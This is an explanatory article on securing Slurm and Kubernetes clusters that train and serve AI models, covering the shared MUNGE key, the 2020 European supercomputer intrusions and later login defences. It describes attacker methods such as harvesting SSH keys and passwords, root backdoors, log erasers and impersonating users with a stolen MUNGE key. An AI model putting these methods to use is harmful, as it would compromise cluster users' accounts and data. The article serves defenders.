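# Security of cluster schedulers and Kubernetes orchestration for AI workloads

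## How shared AI clusters work and what attackers want from them

A computing cluster is a group of machines, joined by a fast network, that many people use as if it were one large computer. A cluster scheduler is software that decides whose program runs on which machines, when, and with what rights. Organisations train and serve many of their AI models on such clusters, and two open-source systems do much of the scheduling. Slurm queues jobs and starts them on the machines of most research clusters. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, estimates that about 65% of the world's high-performance computing (HPC) systems use it, as quoted in *Pwning Supercomputers* (Lazard, 2026). Kubernetes keeps services running in containers and replaces containers that fail.

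A scheduler is an unusually valuable target because it starts programs on other people's behalf on every machine in the cluster. Securing a cluster therefore means checking not only how users log in, but also how each component verifies who sent a request and decides what that person or program may do.

### A training job on Slurm

A hypothetical cluster has 2 login nodes, 1 controller and 64 compute nodes with 8 GPUs each, and 300 people use it. A separate Kubernetes cluster next to it has 16 nodes, also with 8 GPUs each.

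A researcher wants to train a language model on 4 of the compute nodes, which gives her 32 GPUs. She connects over SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, to a login node, a machine that users share for preparing data and submitting jobs. Linux then identifies her by two numbers, a user ID (UID) and a group ID (GID), and checks them whenever she opens a file. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* requires these numbers to match across the cluster. If UID 1032 belonged to one person on the login node and another on a compute node, a job submitted by the first person would belong to the second on that compute node.

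A user submits a script with a list of what it needs, such as the number of nodes and a time limit. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* describes what happens next. The submit command sends the request to Slurm's central process, the controller (slurmctld), with her UID and GID in a credential. On most Slurm clusters, a service called MUNGE authenticates users with one secret key, which is copied to every machine. The controller runs any plugins the site has added to adjust requests, then checks that she is allowed what she requested. For example, it may refuse her access to a partition, a named set of machines with its own rules on users, job size and running time. Her job starts if it has the highest priority and enough nodes are free. Otherwise it waits in the queue. In either case, she gets a job number almost immediately.

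When the nodes come free, her script starts on the first one. To start the training processes on all four, it runs Slurm's launch command, srun, which requests a "job step" from the controller. The controller returns a digitally signed credential listing the resources the step may use. srun passes this credential to the node daemon (slurmd) on the first machine, which checks the signature and forwards the request to the other three. The controller isn't directly involved in this launch, which reduces its load. But the node daemons therefore rely on a signed credential delivered by a user's process, so users must not be able to forge the signature.

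Each node daemon then spawns a helper process, which prepares the network, sets up tracking for the step's processes and switches to the researcher's UID before starting her program. The node daemon must run as root, the Linux account that may do anything on a machine, because it starts and manages jobs for all users. Switching to the researcher's UID matters for security because it limits the program to her own rights.

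Slurm does not move the researcher's program or data to the compute nodes. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, the files must already be on a local disk or on storage that all the nodes can reach. For AI training, that usually means a shared filesystem that holds home directories, datasets and checkpoints. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, used to resume training or to put a finished model into service.) In the common arrangement Lazard describes, every node mounts the same network storage, and file access depends on the user's UID and GID. When the job finishes or runs out of time, the node daemons end any remaining processes and run the site's clean-up script. The checkpoint stays on the shared filesystem under the researcher's UID, the number that has linked the work to her since she submitted the job.

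### A model server on Kubernetes

To put the model into service, a product team packs the serving software into a container. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a container as a bundle of an application with some or all of the libraries and configuration files it needs. A program called a container runtime starts the container, using features of the Linux kernel to limit what its processes can see, how much memory and processor time they can use, and which requests they can make of the kernel. Containers on the same machine normally share one kernel, and a flaw in it or a careless setting can let a program escape its container.

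Kubernetes groups containers into pods, the smallest units it runs, and places each pod on a single machine. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes the components that a request passes through. A team member or an automated release tool first sends the API server, the front end of the control plane, a description of what to keep running, such as two copies of a container with one GPU each. The API server identifies the sender and checks the role-based access control (RBAC) rules, which list the identities that may perform each action on each kind of object. These permissions can apply to the whole cluster or to one namespace, a named division of the cluster.

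If the rules allow the request, the API server records the description in etcd, the database that holds the cluster's state. The controller manager, another part of the control plane (unrelated to Slurm's controller), finds that two pods are missing and creates entries for them. The Kubernetes scheduler picks a machine for each pod based on free resources, policy constraints and where the data sits. On the chosen machine, the kubelet, the Kubernetes process that starts pods and reports on them, has the container runtime start the container and then keeps checking that the container is healthy.

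The running pod has its own identity, called a service account. Kubernetes creates a default one in every new namespace, and a pod uses it unless the team chooses another. The account comes with a token that software in the pod can present to the API server. A plain model server rarely needs the token, but an operator does, because it manages other software in the cluster and holds permissions for that purpose. AI clusters commonly run a GPU operator, which installs and runs GPU drivers and tools. It manages software on every GPU machine, so an intruder who takes it over gains far more than one who takes over a model server.

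### Two starting assumptions

Slurm developed around human users. Each job belongs to a user with an account and runs whatever code that user wrote or downloaded, and the operating system limits it to that user's permissions. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), Prout, Reuther and colleagues, who run a supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, call every HPC user a software developer, though one whose expertise is mostly in other fields. Much of the users' code is a first draft with no security, and the centre cannot review it all. They conclude that teaching thousands of users to write safe code is hopeless and that the system itself has to keep users apart. This argument is hard to dispute for university clusters, where a new class arrives every autumn.

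Kubernetes was developed mainly to run services. A pod may start after the person who requested it has logged off, and it may run for months. Its rights come from its service account and the settings in its specification, and the UID inside the container need not correspond to any employee. Security reviewers therefore check what a token permits and what the pod can reach on its machine and network, whereas on a Slurm cluster they check which files a UID can open and who could impersonate that UID.

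Security problems arise when one system takes on work the other was designed for. For example, when a research group moves its training jobs to Kubernetes, its users run arbitrary code on a platform whose defaults suit services that a company has at least reviewed. Such mixed use is now common. *Building an AI factory on Kubernetes* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the Kubernetes project, describes one team fine-tuning models, another serving them and a third running evaluations, all on a single pool of GPUs.

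### What attackers want, and who they are

The most obvious thing attackers want is computing time. GPUs are expensive to rent, and attackers can mine cryptocurrency on someone else's without paying, as they did in campaigns against Kubeflow, a machine-learning toolkit for Kubernetes. Mining is among the less harmful things an intruder can do, and administrators can notice the high load it causes.

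Credentials for other sites are more valuable to attackers. Researchers often have accounts at several computing centres and store the keys to one in their home directory at another. In the 2020 supercomputer intrusions, stolen logins helped the attackers move between institutions. Prout and colleagues recall that centres in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom went offline, which delayed COVID-19 research. They also list losses that continue after the cleanup, including new grants that go elsewhere and results that nobody can fully trust.

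Data and model weights are themselves targets. Guo and colleagues list sensitive research data, personal information and intellectual property among the things an HPC system stores. Model checkpoints belong on that list too, because one set of files can contain the result of months of training, and an attacker can copy it while leaving the original in place.

An attacker may also want to control what a model learns. Guo and colleagues list corruption, pollution and false data injection among the threats to storage. On an AI cluster, anyone who can write to a training dataset can try to influence the resulting model, and anyone who can overwrite a checkpoint can replace the model outright. On a shared filesystem, file permissions determine who can do either. Tampering is hard to detect because parallel filesystems are often too large and change too quickly for regular integrity checks of all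 their data.

Outsiders have to come in through internet-facing systems, by guessing passwords, hijacking sessions or finding an exposed service. Someone with a stolen account already has a valid UID and can submit jobs like any other user. Legitimate users can also be a threat, whether malicious or accidental, as Guo and colleagues distinguish them. A user might accidentally delete the wrong directory, or make a folder readable to all 300 people because a collaborator could not open it. Prout and colleagues note that users of a shared system can see one another's processes by default, and that most schedulers show everyone's jobs. A curious user can therefore learn a good deal about a confidential project from job names, commands and directory paths.

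### The four zones of NIST's guidance

In NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-223, Guo and colleagues divide an HPC system into four zones so that sites can compare threats and defences in the same terms. They present the publication as a conceptual guide rather than a checklist.

The access zone holds the login nodes, web portals and machines for transferring data. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks. Its machines resemble ordinary company servers, so ordinary security tools work there. The management zone holds the scheduler's central services, the configuration system and the logs. Ordinary users have no reason to log in to it, and administrators should reach it through extra controls such as a bastion host, a guarded gateway machine. The computing zone is the pool of compute nodes. Several users' code may run side by side there, and fast links between machines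 can bypass the kernel and its protections. The storage zone holds the filesystems. For most of these, the machine that mounts the filesystem enforces the access rules, so the guide warns that a rogue machine that mounts one controls all the data on it.

On the example cluster, the 2 login nodes are in the access zone, the controller is in the management zone, the 64 compute nodes are in the computing zone and the file servers are in the storage zone. But Guo and colleagues themselves warn that, depending on configuration, root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the HPC zones. MUNGE creates this risk because it uses the same key on all 67 Slurm machines, which span three of the four zones. Lazard points out that an attacker with root on any one of them can read the key and impersonate any user on the whole cluster. Lazard also reports that sites accept this because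 the nodes are nearly identical, so a flaw that yields root on one would normally work on the rest. That is true of many clusters, but it is a poor defence of the design, because an attacker can also gain root on a single machine through a stolen administrator password or a botched repair.

SP 800-234 is the prescriptive companion to SP 800-223, which is descriptive. NIST released the final version of SP 800-234 on 4 May 2026, a year after the public draft, according to the news page of its *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. The document is an "overlay", a set of adjustments to an existing catalogue of security controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems and tailor 60 controls to HPC, explicitly taking AI model training into account. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues,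 2025), contained 288 controls, made up of the baseline's 287 and a limit on simultaneous sessions.

The draft sets access rules for each zone. All authorised accounts may enter the access zone, but only administrators may enter the management zone or log in to storage servers. Users may access a compute node only when the scheduler has assigned it to them. Everyone needs multi-factor authentication (a second proof besides the password or key) to log in, and again to change identity once inside. They may move between nodes under the same identity without it. Administrators with root access should run their own research under a separate ordinary account. The last user's data must be cleared from GPUs and other accelerators before the next user starts.

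Much of the tailoring loosens the baseline, though. The draft accepts that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may be impractical and suggests private networks that outsiders cannot route to. It also accepts that scanning a large shared filesystem may be infeasible, and notes that sites often set the reauthentication interval to infinity to avoid breaking long jobs. These concessions are sensible given how such machines work, but they mean that a cluster can follow the overlay and still depend heavily on keeping attackers out.

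### Three levels of tenancy

Who shares the cluster determines how much that dependence matters. A tenant is a user, team or customer who shares the cluster with others and should not be able to access their data or jobs. Three levels cover most cases.

Some clusters serve a single team whose members trust one another. They are allowed to read one another's files and would share their data if asked, so security mainly involves keeping outsiders out and limiting accidents. Each person still needs a separate account, so that the logs show who did what and administrators can close one stolen login without locking out everyone else. Few people should have root access. Backups need more attention than they usually get, because HPC centres often don't back up user data by default.

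Teams in one organisation share an employer and its rules, but some handle data that the others must not see. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* page assumes some trust between members of such teams but still calls RBAC, quotas and network policies essential. On Slurm, the equivalent controls are file permissions based on approved project groups, job listings that hide other users' jobs, and limits on which compute nodes each user can log in to. Sharing should require a deliberate, approved choice by the user, and one team's mistake should not expose another team. The teams can share a kernel and a scheduler if administrators patch both quickly.

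Some tenants are strangers, typically customers of a cloud or hosting company. The cluster's operator must assume that one of them will run hostile code and look for flaws in the kernel, the GPU driver and the scheduler. File permissions and namespaces alone are not enough protection against this. Kubernetes (2021) notes that giving each tenant a separate cluster costs more in hardware and administration than giving each a separate control plane over shared worker machines, but that the cheaper option leaves the risks of sharing those machines. For strangers, it is safer to give each tenant its own physical or virtual machines, so that they share no kernel, along with separate networks and storage credentials. On Slurm, each tenant also needs separate authentication keys and, in practice, its own Slurm cluster. The draft of SP 800-234 acknowledges that a multi-tenant system may need its own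 overlay.

Real clusters do not always fit one level. Prout and colleagues observe that HPC users often come from several organisations with different rules and goals, which puts many academic centres between the second and third levels. A site in that position should plan for the tenant it knows least. The levels also describe only the rightful owners of the accounts, so anyone who steals a password becomes an unknown user, even on a cluster that belongs to one close-knit team.

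### Who relies on whom in the example cluster

The 300 users of the example cluster belong to several teams in one organisation. Each row of the table gives a claim that a component acts on, the proof that the component checks, and who could falsely produce that proof under common settings.

| Component | Claim it acts on | Proof it checks | Who could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login node | This connection belongs to a certain user | Password or key, with a second factor if the site demands one | Anyone who has stolen all the proofs the site asks for |
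| Slurm controller | This job request comes from a certain UID | MUNGE credential | Root on any of the 67 Slurm machines |
| Node daemon | This user may start this step on these nodes | Signed step credential, by default also from MUNGE | Root on any of the 67 Slurm machines |
| Shared filesystem | This read or write comes from a certain UID | Often only the UID that the mounting machine supplies | Root on any machine that mounts it |
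| Kubernetes API server | This request comes from a certain person or service account | Certificate or token | Anyone with a copy of the token or of the certificate's private key |
| Kubelet | This pod belongs on this machine | Authenticated connection to the API server | Whoever controls the API server or its database |

The two clusters are nominally separate, but the model has to get from one to the other. The easy way is to mount the shared filesystem on the 16 Kubernetes machines as well. Anyone with root on one of those machines could then read or alter the researchers' files, and an attacker who escaped a container there could reach datasets unrelated to the model being served. Copying each finished checkpoint to a separate store that the Kubernetes machines can read but not change prevents this, but adds a step to every release.

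## Controlling logins after the 2020 supercomputer intrusions

Until 2020, many research centres required only a password or an SSH key to log in. In May of that year, centres across Europe discovered that intruders had been stealing these credentials at one site and using them to log in at the next. At least a dozen organisations in Britain, Germany and Switzerland had to disable systems, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*.

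### The shutdowns of May 2020

The University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, on Monday 11 May. Its manufacturer, Cray/HPE, had recognised traces of an attack that another site had warned it about, according to the *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). On the same day the German state of Baden-Württemberg took five systems offline, which bwHPC's *IT security incident* lists as bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and the Technical University of Dresden followed within days. By Saturday the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) had also found malicious activity and suspended outside access, SecurityWeek reported in *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers*. Some closures were precautions, such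 as that of Isambard, a regional British machine whose staff had no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020).

The most detailed public account of the intruders' methods comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which ran two of the five systems in Baden-Württemberg. Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues report in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* that every attack on these systems began with an ordinary SSH login using a real user's stolen credentials. The intruders then gained root access and left a backdoor, a small program that gave root access to any user who ran it, so repairing the flaw they had first exploited to gain root would not have shut them out. A second program erased their traces from the log files, according to Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020).

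Root access let the intruders read every user's files, and they used it mainly to collect more credentials. Buchmüller and colleagues list private SSH keys, password hashes, command histories, password-manager databases and configuration files containing passwords. In slides for a talk of the same title, Buchmüller (2020) adds that the intruders also read SSH logs and settings to find their next targets. She dates the break-ins between November 2019 and March 2020, so at many centres the intruders had two months or more before anyone noticed.

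The logins came through compromised academic networks in Poland and China, but that route is little evidence of who was behind them. Dieter Kranzlmüller, the director of LRZ, declined to blame China in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020). LRZ's machines kept running jobs while users were locked out, and he planned to reopen logins only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so that staff could watch more closely.

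### Why SSH keys carried the intruders so far

An SSH key pair consists of a public key and a private key. The user copies the public key to every machine she wants to log in to and keeps the private key, which she uses to prove that the pair is hers. She can then copy files and submit jobs remotely without entering a password each time. She can encrypt the private key with a passphrase, but the software also accepts an empty passphrase, which leaves the key unencrypted.

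Users may leave a key's passphrase empty because they were told to, not out of carelessness. A University of Reading guide tells users to omit it because the university's login has a second factor anyway. That reasoning holds only if the user never installs the same key at a centre that lacks a second factor.

In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026), a mathematician who led the University of Bath's response to the intrusions, observes that researchers accumulate accounts at several centres as they move up from a university cluster to regional and national machines. He points out that if a researcher has left a private key on a cluster, an intruder can use two files stored beside it to find where else the key might work. One is SSH's list of the machines the user has connected to, and the other is a settings file that can hold the user name and key for each machine.

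The administrator at the next centre can do little about this, because she has only the public key. It doesn't show which machines hold copies of the private key, or whether the private key has a strong passphrase or none, so she cannot enforce a rule against empty passphrases from the server. Even a passphrase may only delay intruders, since the KIT team found hints that they had tried to crack passphrases on machines set aside for the purpose.

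Some users rely on agent forwarding to avoid storing keys on clusters. An SSH agent is a background program that holds unlocked keys on the user's own computer, and forwarding lets a remote machine send it requests to authenticate further logins. The keys stay on the user's computer, but anyone with root on the remote machine can send the same requests while the user is connected. FAU's *HPC Café* (2024), a training session at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, advises users not to forward their agents at all, and KIT disabled the feature after the attack.

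The cleanup therefore spreads as widely as the intrusion. RWTH Aachen University, whose own cluster was not compromised, told its researchers to replace every password and key stored on an affected system. Its *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) extends this advice to every other system they had logged in to from there.

### Twelve days at the University of Bath

Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students, and about 3,000 processor cores, compared with ARCHER's 120,000. The university allowed no sensitive data on it, which made the incident easier to handle. But Bath had no incident plan for the cluster, and the manager who ran it was on paternity leave.

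The first warning reached the system administrator of the Balena cluster at 23:23 on 11 May, in a forwarded e-mail with a weak subject line. By the next afternoon an improvised team had asked Davenport to take command and identified one account with onward access to Balena. At 18:04 the administrator reported no sign that anyone had gained root, but recommended blocking outgoing connections so that intruders could not use Balena to reach other systems, and Davenport approved this three minutes later. On the morning of 13 May Davenport found that the spam filter had been catching the team's e-mails about the incident. That afternoon the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena after all, and at 15:27 told users that it was offline.

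Balena's users logged in with the same password they used for university e-mail and everything else. Standard practice would have been to reset the passwords of all 25,000 people at the university. But students were to begin their first online examinations on 18 May, and a mass reset the weekend before could have locked many of them out. Davenport therefore required new passwords only from people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May, when an intruder might have recorded what they typed. The team had no evidence of this but could not rule it out. The decision was sensible given the examinations, although Davenport concedes that the team should have been clearer about which users were at risk.

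The team was more hesitant about keys. Late on 13 May, Isambard's staff suggested disabling all SSH keys because the attack had probably spread through them. Davenport noted that this would cause users considerable trouble. The next morning, the university's deputy director of technology approved a message to users that did not mention keys. Davenport's timeline records no later decision to disable the keys. If the old keys stayed valid, attackers could still have used them to log in after the passwords were changed.

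Balena returned to service on 22 May. The administrator had spent days trying to build a newer version of its operating system, but nobody knew how the intruders had gained root, so the team couldn't tell whether the newer version was any safer. They settled for the old version with updates. Bath usually updated the machine only once a year, partly because emptying it of week-long jobs takes so long.

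Davenport is most critical of how warnings spread. News of the attack passed from Jülich to Cray in Germany, then to Cray's British office, and then to ARCHER. Regional centres in Britain shared details mostly among themselves, and universities without a link to one learned even less than Bath did.

### How the intruders gained root, and whether they were mining

Press reports in May 2020 said the intruders gained root access through a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2019-15666, and Silicon UK attributed the finding to Cado Security. Cado's post, however, only quotes an anonymous comment on the website Slashdot saying that the intruders were "possibly" using that flaw. The commenter claimed to work in British supercomputing.

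Buchmüller's slides offer better evidence because they rest on files that investigators recovered. The investigators found two programs for gaining root, on two different systems, both apparently adapted from published demonstration code for two other flaws. Buchmüller infers that the attackers kept an up-to-date collection of such programs. In June 2026, Davenport nevertheless maintained that the method was still publicly unknown, and suspected a zero-day, a flaw that had no patch.

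These accounts can all be true of different machines. But an old system updated once a year may well have had unpatched published flaws, so a zero-day isn't needed to explain Bath's case. KIT's two programs are not enough to establish what happened at the dozen or so other organisations.

The second dispute is about motive. The European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, warned that a group was hijacking academic machines to mine cryptocurrency, and much of the press applied this explanation to every closure. But the University of Edinburgh called reports of mining at ARCHER incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). The KIT team found no miners on most systems. Kranzlmüller called mining an unproven hypothesis and said LRZ would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption. Davenport also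 doubts the mining story and suggests it may have been camouflage.

A simpler explanation is that reporters merged separate attacks. EGI (2020) described two incidents that might or might not be related, and reported mining malware only "in some instances". Cado's analysis links contact with a mining server to the first incident, and the backdoor and log eraser to the second. The British attacks appear to belong to the second, because another centre sent Bath a log eraser's digital fingerprint that exactly matches one on Cado's list. After months of investigation with CERN's security team and others, M.Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021), in *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, distinguished three campaigns against research computing. One involved mining, but in the most widespread campaign the attackers left no program that would reveal their purpose.

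That does not fully rule out the camouflage theory. Some of the internet addresses behind the three campaigns overlap, which the two researchers find odd, and they could not determine whether the campaigns were connected.

### Kobalos and the theft of typed passwords

The earliest of the three campaigns used Kobalos, a backdoor that M.Léveillé and Sanmillan of the security company ESET discovered and analyzed. One victim traced its infection to late 2019. Kobalos lets its operators read and write files, run commands and route their connections through other infected servers, but it does not mine cryptocurrency. An internet-wide scan found only tens of infected machines, but they included supercomputers, university servers, and machines at a large Asian internet provider and a North American security company.

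The researchers also found a doctored copy of the SSH program on most of the infected machines they investigated. Whenever someone used it to connect to another system, it recorded the user name, password and destination. If people from several universities worked on one such machine, each could have exposed a login at their own university. The researchers believe that Kobalos may have spread this way, though they have no direct evidence of how its operators first gained administrator rights. Since some of the machines ran outdated or unsupported software, they think the operators more likely exploited a known flaw than an undisclosed one.

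Buchmüller also lists manipulated SSH programs among the intruders' methods in the wider attacks. Either both groups did this, or two groups broke into some of the centres. The difference hardly matters to a defender. A strong passphrase protects a copied key file, but even a strong password offers no protection when the user types it into an SSH program the intruder controls.

### Second factors

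In the first days, centres disagreed about which logins to accept. KIT banned SSH keys and accepted only passwords. GWDG's *Information* (2020) announced that GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen, was ending password logins and requiring keys. ARCHER required both a key and a password. The intruders had been collecting keys and passwords from the same machines, so reopening with only one of them offered weak protection. Requiring both was safer, but someone who had stolen one might also have stolen the other.

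A true second factor is something an intruder cannot copy from a cluster, usually a one-time code from a phone app or a hardware token. In 2020 it would have stopped most of the intruders' moves between centres, because a key found at one would not have been enough to log in at another. It would also have made the passwords recorded by the doctored SSH program much less useful. It would not have prevented an intruder already inside from becoming root or taking over a connection that a legitimate user had opened.

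Most centres relax the rule so that users do not have to keep typing codes. ARCHER's successor, ARCHER2, requires a code once every 10 hours for each account and each computer the user connects from, according to EPCC's *Connecting to ARCHER2 and transferring data* (2023). At KIT, a login with a code and a password unlocks the user's registered keys for an hour. The window needs to be short because a thief with a copy of one of those keys could log in during that hour. ARCHER2's window is much longer, but it is tied to one computer, which makes it harder to abuse from elsewhere.

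Requiring a second login factor disrupts automated work most. At the HPC-UK meeting on 26 May 2020, participants discussed whether the requirement was overkill that would stifle research. According to the notes, it was a reasonable way to limit an intruder's movement between sites. Participants also said it would break workflow programs that submit jobs unattended and large transfers that reuse one approved connection. One remedy they discussed was to run the workflow software on a machine inside the cluster's perimeter, where it needs no new login.

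KIT's ban on keys had already cut such workflows off from its clusters. Within six weeks its staff built a second factor and a separate "command key" for automation. A command key works at any time without a code, but it can run only one command, from one address or a small network. If the attackers in 2020 had stolen a command key, they could have repeated that command from the permitted address or network, but they could not have opened a shell. Each key needs an administrator's approval and expires after a month, which makes more work for administrators and for the researchers who have to renew it.

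KIT also stopped accepting keys stored in home directories and now keeps users' keys in a central register. The centre can therefore enforce expiry dates, and an intruder who can write to a home directory can't get back in by adding a key there.

A second factor also adds a service that can fail. On 11 August 2025, work on an account database blocked all logins to ARCHER2 for 27 minutes, according to its service history (ARCHER2, 2026). At KIT, users lost their only registered token when they replaced a phone or reinstalled a computer, so the staff now urge everyone to register a second token or print backup codes.

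### Short-lived certificates

An SSH certificate is a user's public key, signed by the centre and given an expiry date. The cluster accepts it because of the signature. Once it expires, the user can't log in with the matching private key until they get a new certificate. This largely solves the problem that administrators don't know how users look after their keys.

CSCS's *Using SSH* now rules out password logins and describes certificates that last one day by default. Users must set up multi-factor authentication to get one, and can revoke it across all the centre's systems at once. CSC, the Finnish computing centre, requires 24-hour certificates on its Roihu system. If centres had used such certificates in 2019, a key that an intruder copied in November would have stopped working within a day. An intruder who used it within hours would still have got in, and KIT found that the intruders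 did use unprotected keys immediately. Certificates would therefore have slowed the spread and ended it sooner, but fast-moving intruders could still have made some of the same jumps.

For automated work, CSCS issues certificates that last one minute. An open session continues after its certificate expires, but a script that reconnects for each command needs a new certificate every time. A script that checks the job queue every five minutes would request 288 a day. The script requests each certificate with an API key, which is a long-lived secret. CSCS's *Service Accounts* tells users to store the key securely and keep it out of their general login settings. Because anyone who steals the key can also request certificates, the arrangement suits a well-guarded release system better than a script in a user's home directory.

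### Outgoing connections and entry hosts

Bath's first countermeasure, blocking outgoing connections, protects other centres more than the cluster. It would have stopped intruders from jumping directly from one centre to another, and miners from reaching their server. But the intruders copied keys and lists of targets, which they could use from any other machine they controlled. A permanent block also interferes with legitimate work, since researchers fetch code, download datasets and send results to other centres. A site can allow approved destinations, if someone maintains the list, and move large transfers to dedicated machines.

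Hardened entry hosts address what happens after a stolen login succeeds. CSCS requires everyone to reach its clusters through a gateway machine, which gives the centre a single place to monitor and cut off access. Automated scripts can pass through the gateway with a few lines of configuration. One of the two setups CSCS describes uses agent forwarding, which exposes users to anyone who gains root on the gateway. The other setup avoids this risk, and a cautious site should permit only that one.

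KIT changed how its systems mount storage so that Linux ignores the file setting that made the 2020 backdoor work. An intruder with root access could still leave a backdoor elsewhere, so KIT also scans for such files. These measures would have made the intruders easier to find, though they would not have kept them out. They barely disrupt automated workflows.

The affected centres have ended up with rather different combinations, and at different speeds.

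| Centre | First response in 2020 | What it has adopted since |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, now ARCHER2 | New passwords and keys for everyone, both required at login | Key with a passphrase, plus a one-time code |
| KIT | Full reinstallation, no SSH keys | One-time codes since summer 2020; keys expire after six months |
| LRZ | New passwords and keys, restricted hours | Two factors on all HPC systems since September 2023 |
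| CSCS | Outside access suspended | One-day certificates and a compulsory gateway |
| Bath | New passwords for recent users | A new cluster with duplicate head nodes, so that one set can serve users while staff update the other |

LRZ took more than three years to adopt a rule that KIT introduced in a few months. RWTH Aachen had escaped the attack but cited it in *Cluster security* (2024) when it made a second factor compulsory in January 2024.

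One-day certificates are the best starting point for the example cluster, provided that users need a one-time code to get one. Most of the 300 users would then type a code once a day. The few who run automated workflows could have keys restricted to one command and one address, and there would be few enough of these keys for a small team to review. With 2 login nodes, administrators can also patch one while the other stays open, which avoids the choice Bath faced between updating late and closing the cluster.

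## Proving identity to the Slurm scheduler

Slurm has to verify who sent each request, even after the user has logged in. The controller runs on a different machine from the user's commands, so it can't directly check which account started them. Most clusters use a MUNGE credential for this, a short string of text that certifies the user's UID and GID.

Before MUNGE, a common approach was to forward the user's identity to other machines over connections that only root could open. According to MUNGE's overview page, the number of such connections was limited, and the receiving machine could not check that the identity was authentic.

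### How a MUNGE credential works

Suppose a researcher with UID 1032 submits a job from a login node. The submit command requests a credential from the MUNGE daemon on the same machine. According to the MUNGE manual, the daemon itself determines the requesting program's UID and GID, so she can't enter someone else's number. It combines both numbers with the current time and any data Slurm attaches. Then it compresses the data, computes a message authentication code (MAC), encrypts the result and returns it as text. A MAC is a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the secret key. If she changed 1032 to 1033, the MAC would no longer match.

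The submit command sends the credential to the controller, which passes it to the MUNGE daemon on its own machine. The daemon recomputes the MAC to confirm that the contents are unaltered. If the credential names a user or group allowed to decode it, the daemon checks that restriction next. It then compares the time stamp with its own clock and rejects the credential if it is too old. SchedMD's *slurm.conf* gives the usual lifetime as 300 seconds, so a machine whose clock is six minutes off can't authenticate. Finally, the daemon checks whether it has already decoded the same credential, which would suggest that someone had copied and resent it.

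This last check covers only one machine, so a compute node could still accept an unexpired credential that the controller has already accepted. A program can prevent this by putting the destination's address inside the credential. Slurm also has an option that requires every credential to include extra protection against such reuse. Sites can turn it on once all their daemons run version 20.11.9, 21.08.8 or newer and all jobs from before the upgrade have finished.

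A more serious limitation of the design is that the same key both makes and checks credentials. A compute node mostly needs to check them, but with the key it can also make them.

### One key on 67 machines

All 67 Slurm machines in the example cluster hold the MUNGE key, because SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* requires a copy on every machine where users submit jobs or Slurm's daemons run. A separate machine for Slurm's accounting service would also need a copy. Only the account that runs MUNGE is allowed to read the key file, but root can bypass this restriction.

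An intruder with root on one machine can therefore start jobs under the UID of any of the 300 users and access that user's files. Lazard notes that a node daemon can refuse to start jobs as root, but that the intruder can instead impersonate an administrator whose account is allowed to run commands as root.

Root doesn't need to copy the key to do this, because root can switch to any UID and request a credential as that user. But if administrators discover the intrusion and reinstall the node, a stolen key still works for anyone who can reach the Slurm daemons over the network, until every machine has a new key.

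Sites defend this design by arguing that all nodes are alike anyway, and the risk it adds depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose each of 67 machines has a 1% chance per year of being compromised. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one machine is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.99^67, or about 49%. If the machines are so alike that an intruder compromises all of them or none, the chance stays at 1% and the 66 extra copies of the key add no risk.

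An attack that works on one of the 64 compute nodes may work on nearly all of them, but the login nodes are exposed in other ways because they accept connections from outside, serve many users at once and run software that compute nodes lack, such as file-transfer tools. A flaw in one of those tools could give an intruder root on a login node only, and the key would then extend the damage to the other 66 machines. Machines also differ in their patches, because administrators can update a login node in minutes, whereas a compute node may have to wait for a week-long job to finish.

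Nodes that run containers weaken the defence further. If only 8 of the 64 compute nodes have a container runtime, a flaw in that runtime exposes those 8, but the key on them is valid on all 64. Some sites now run Slurm inside Kubernetes. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) describes an operator that runs each Slurm compute node as a pod containing the node daemon, and the login nodes as pods that users reach over SSH. The node daemon needs the shared key, so its pod has to contain it. Anyone whose Kubernetes permissions allow them to read the key can then impersonate Slurm users without ever having been root on a Slurm machine.

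The defence is therefore reasonable for a rack of identical compute nodes but poor for a whole cluster. A site can reduce the exposure by keeping the key off machines that don't submit or run jobs, such as data-transfer servers. It should also give each cluster its own key. If two clusters share an accounting database, Slurm can use a second MUNGE daemon with a separate key for traffic to the database, according to SchedMD's configuration manual.

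### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

In this design, an intruder normally has to become root before stealing the key. But on 10 February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer disclosed a flaw that let an ordinary local user extract key material from the MUNGE daemon's memory (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*).

Lazard, of the security company LEXFO, found it during a five-day security test of a customer's cluster. On the first day, Lazard learned from the customer's documentation that MUNGE was one of the most critical components, but didn't have time to read all the source code. Lazard instead used fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. The fuzzer started from two valid messages and caused several crashes within 15 minutes.

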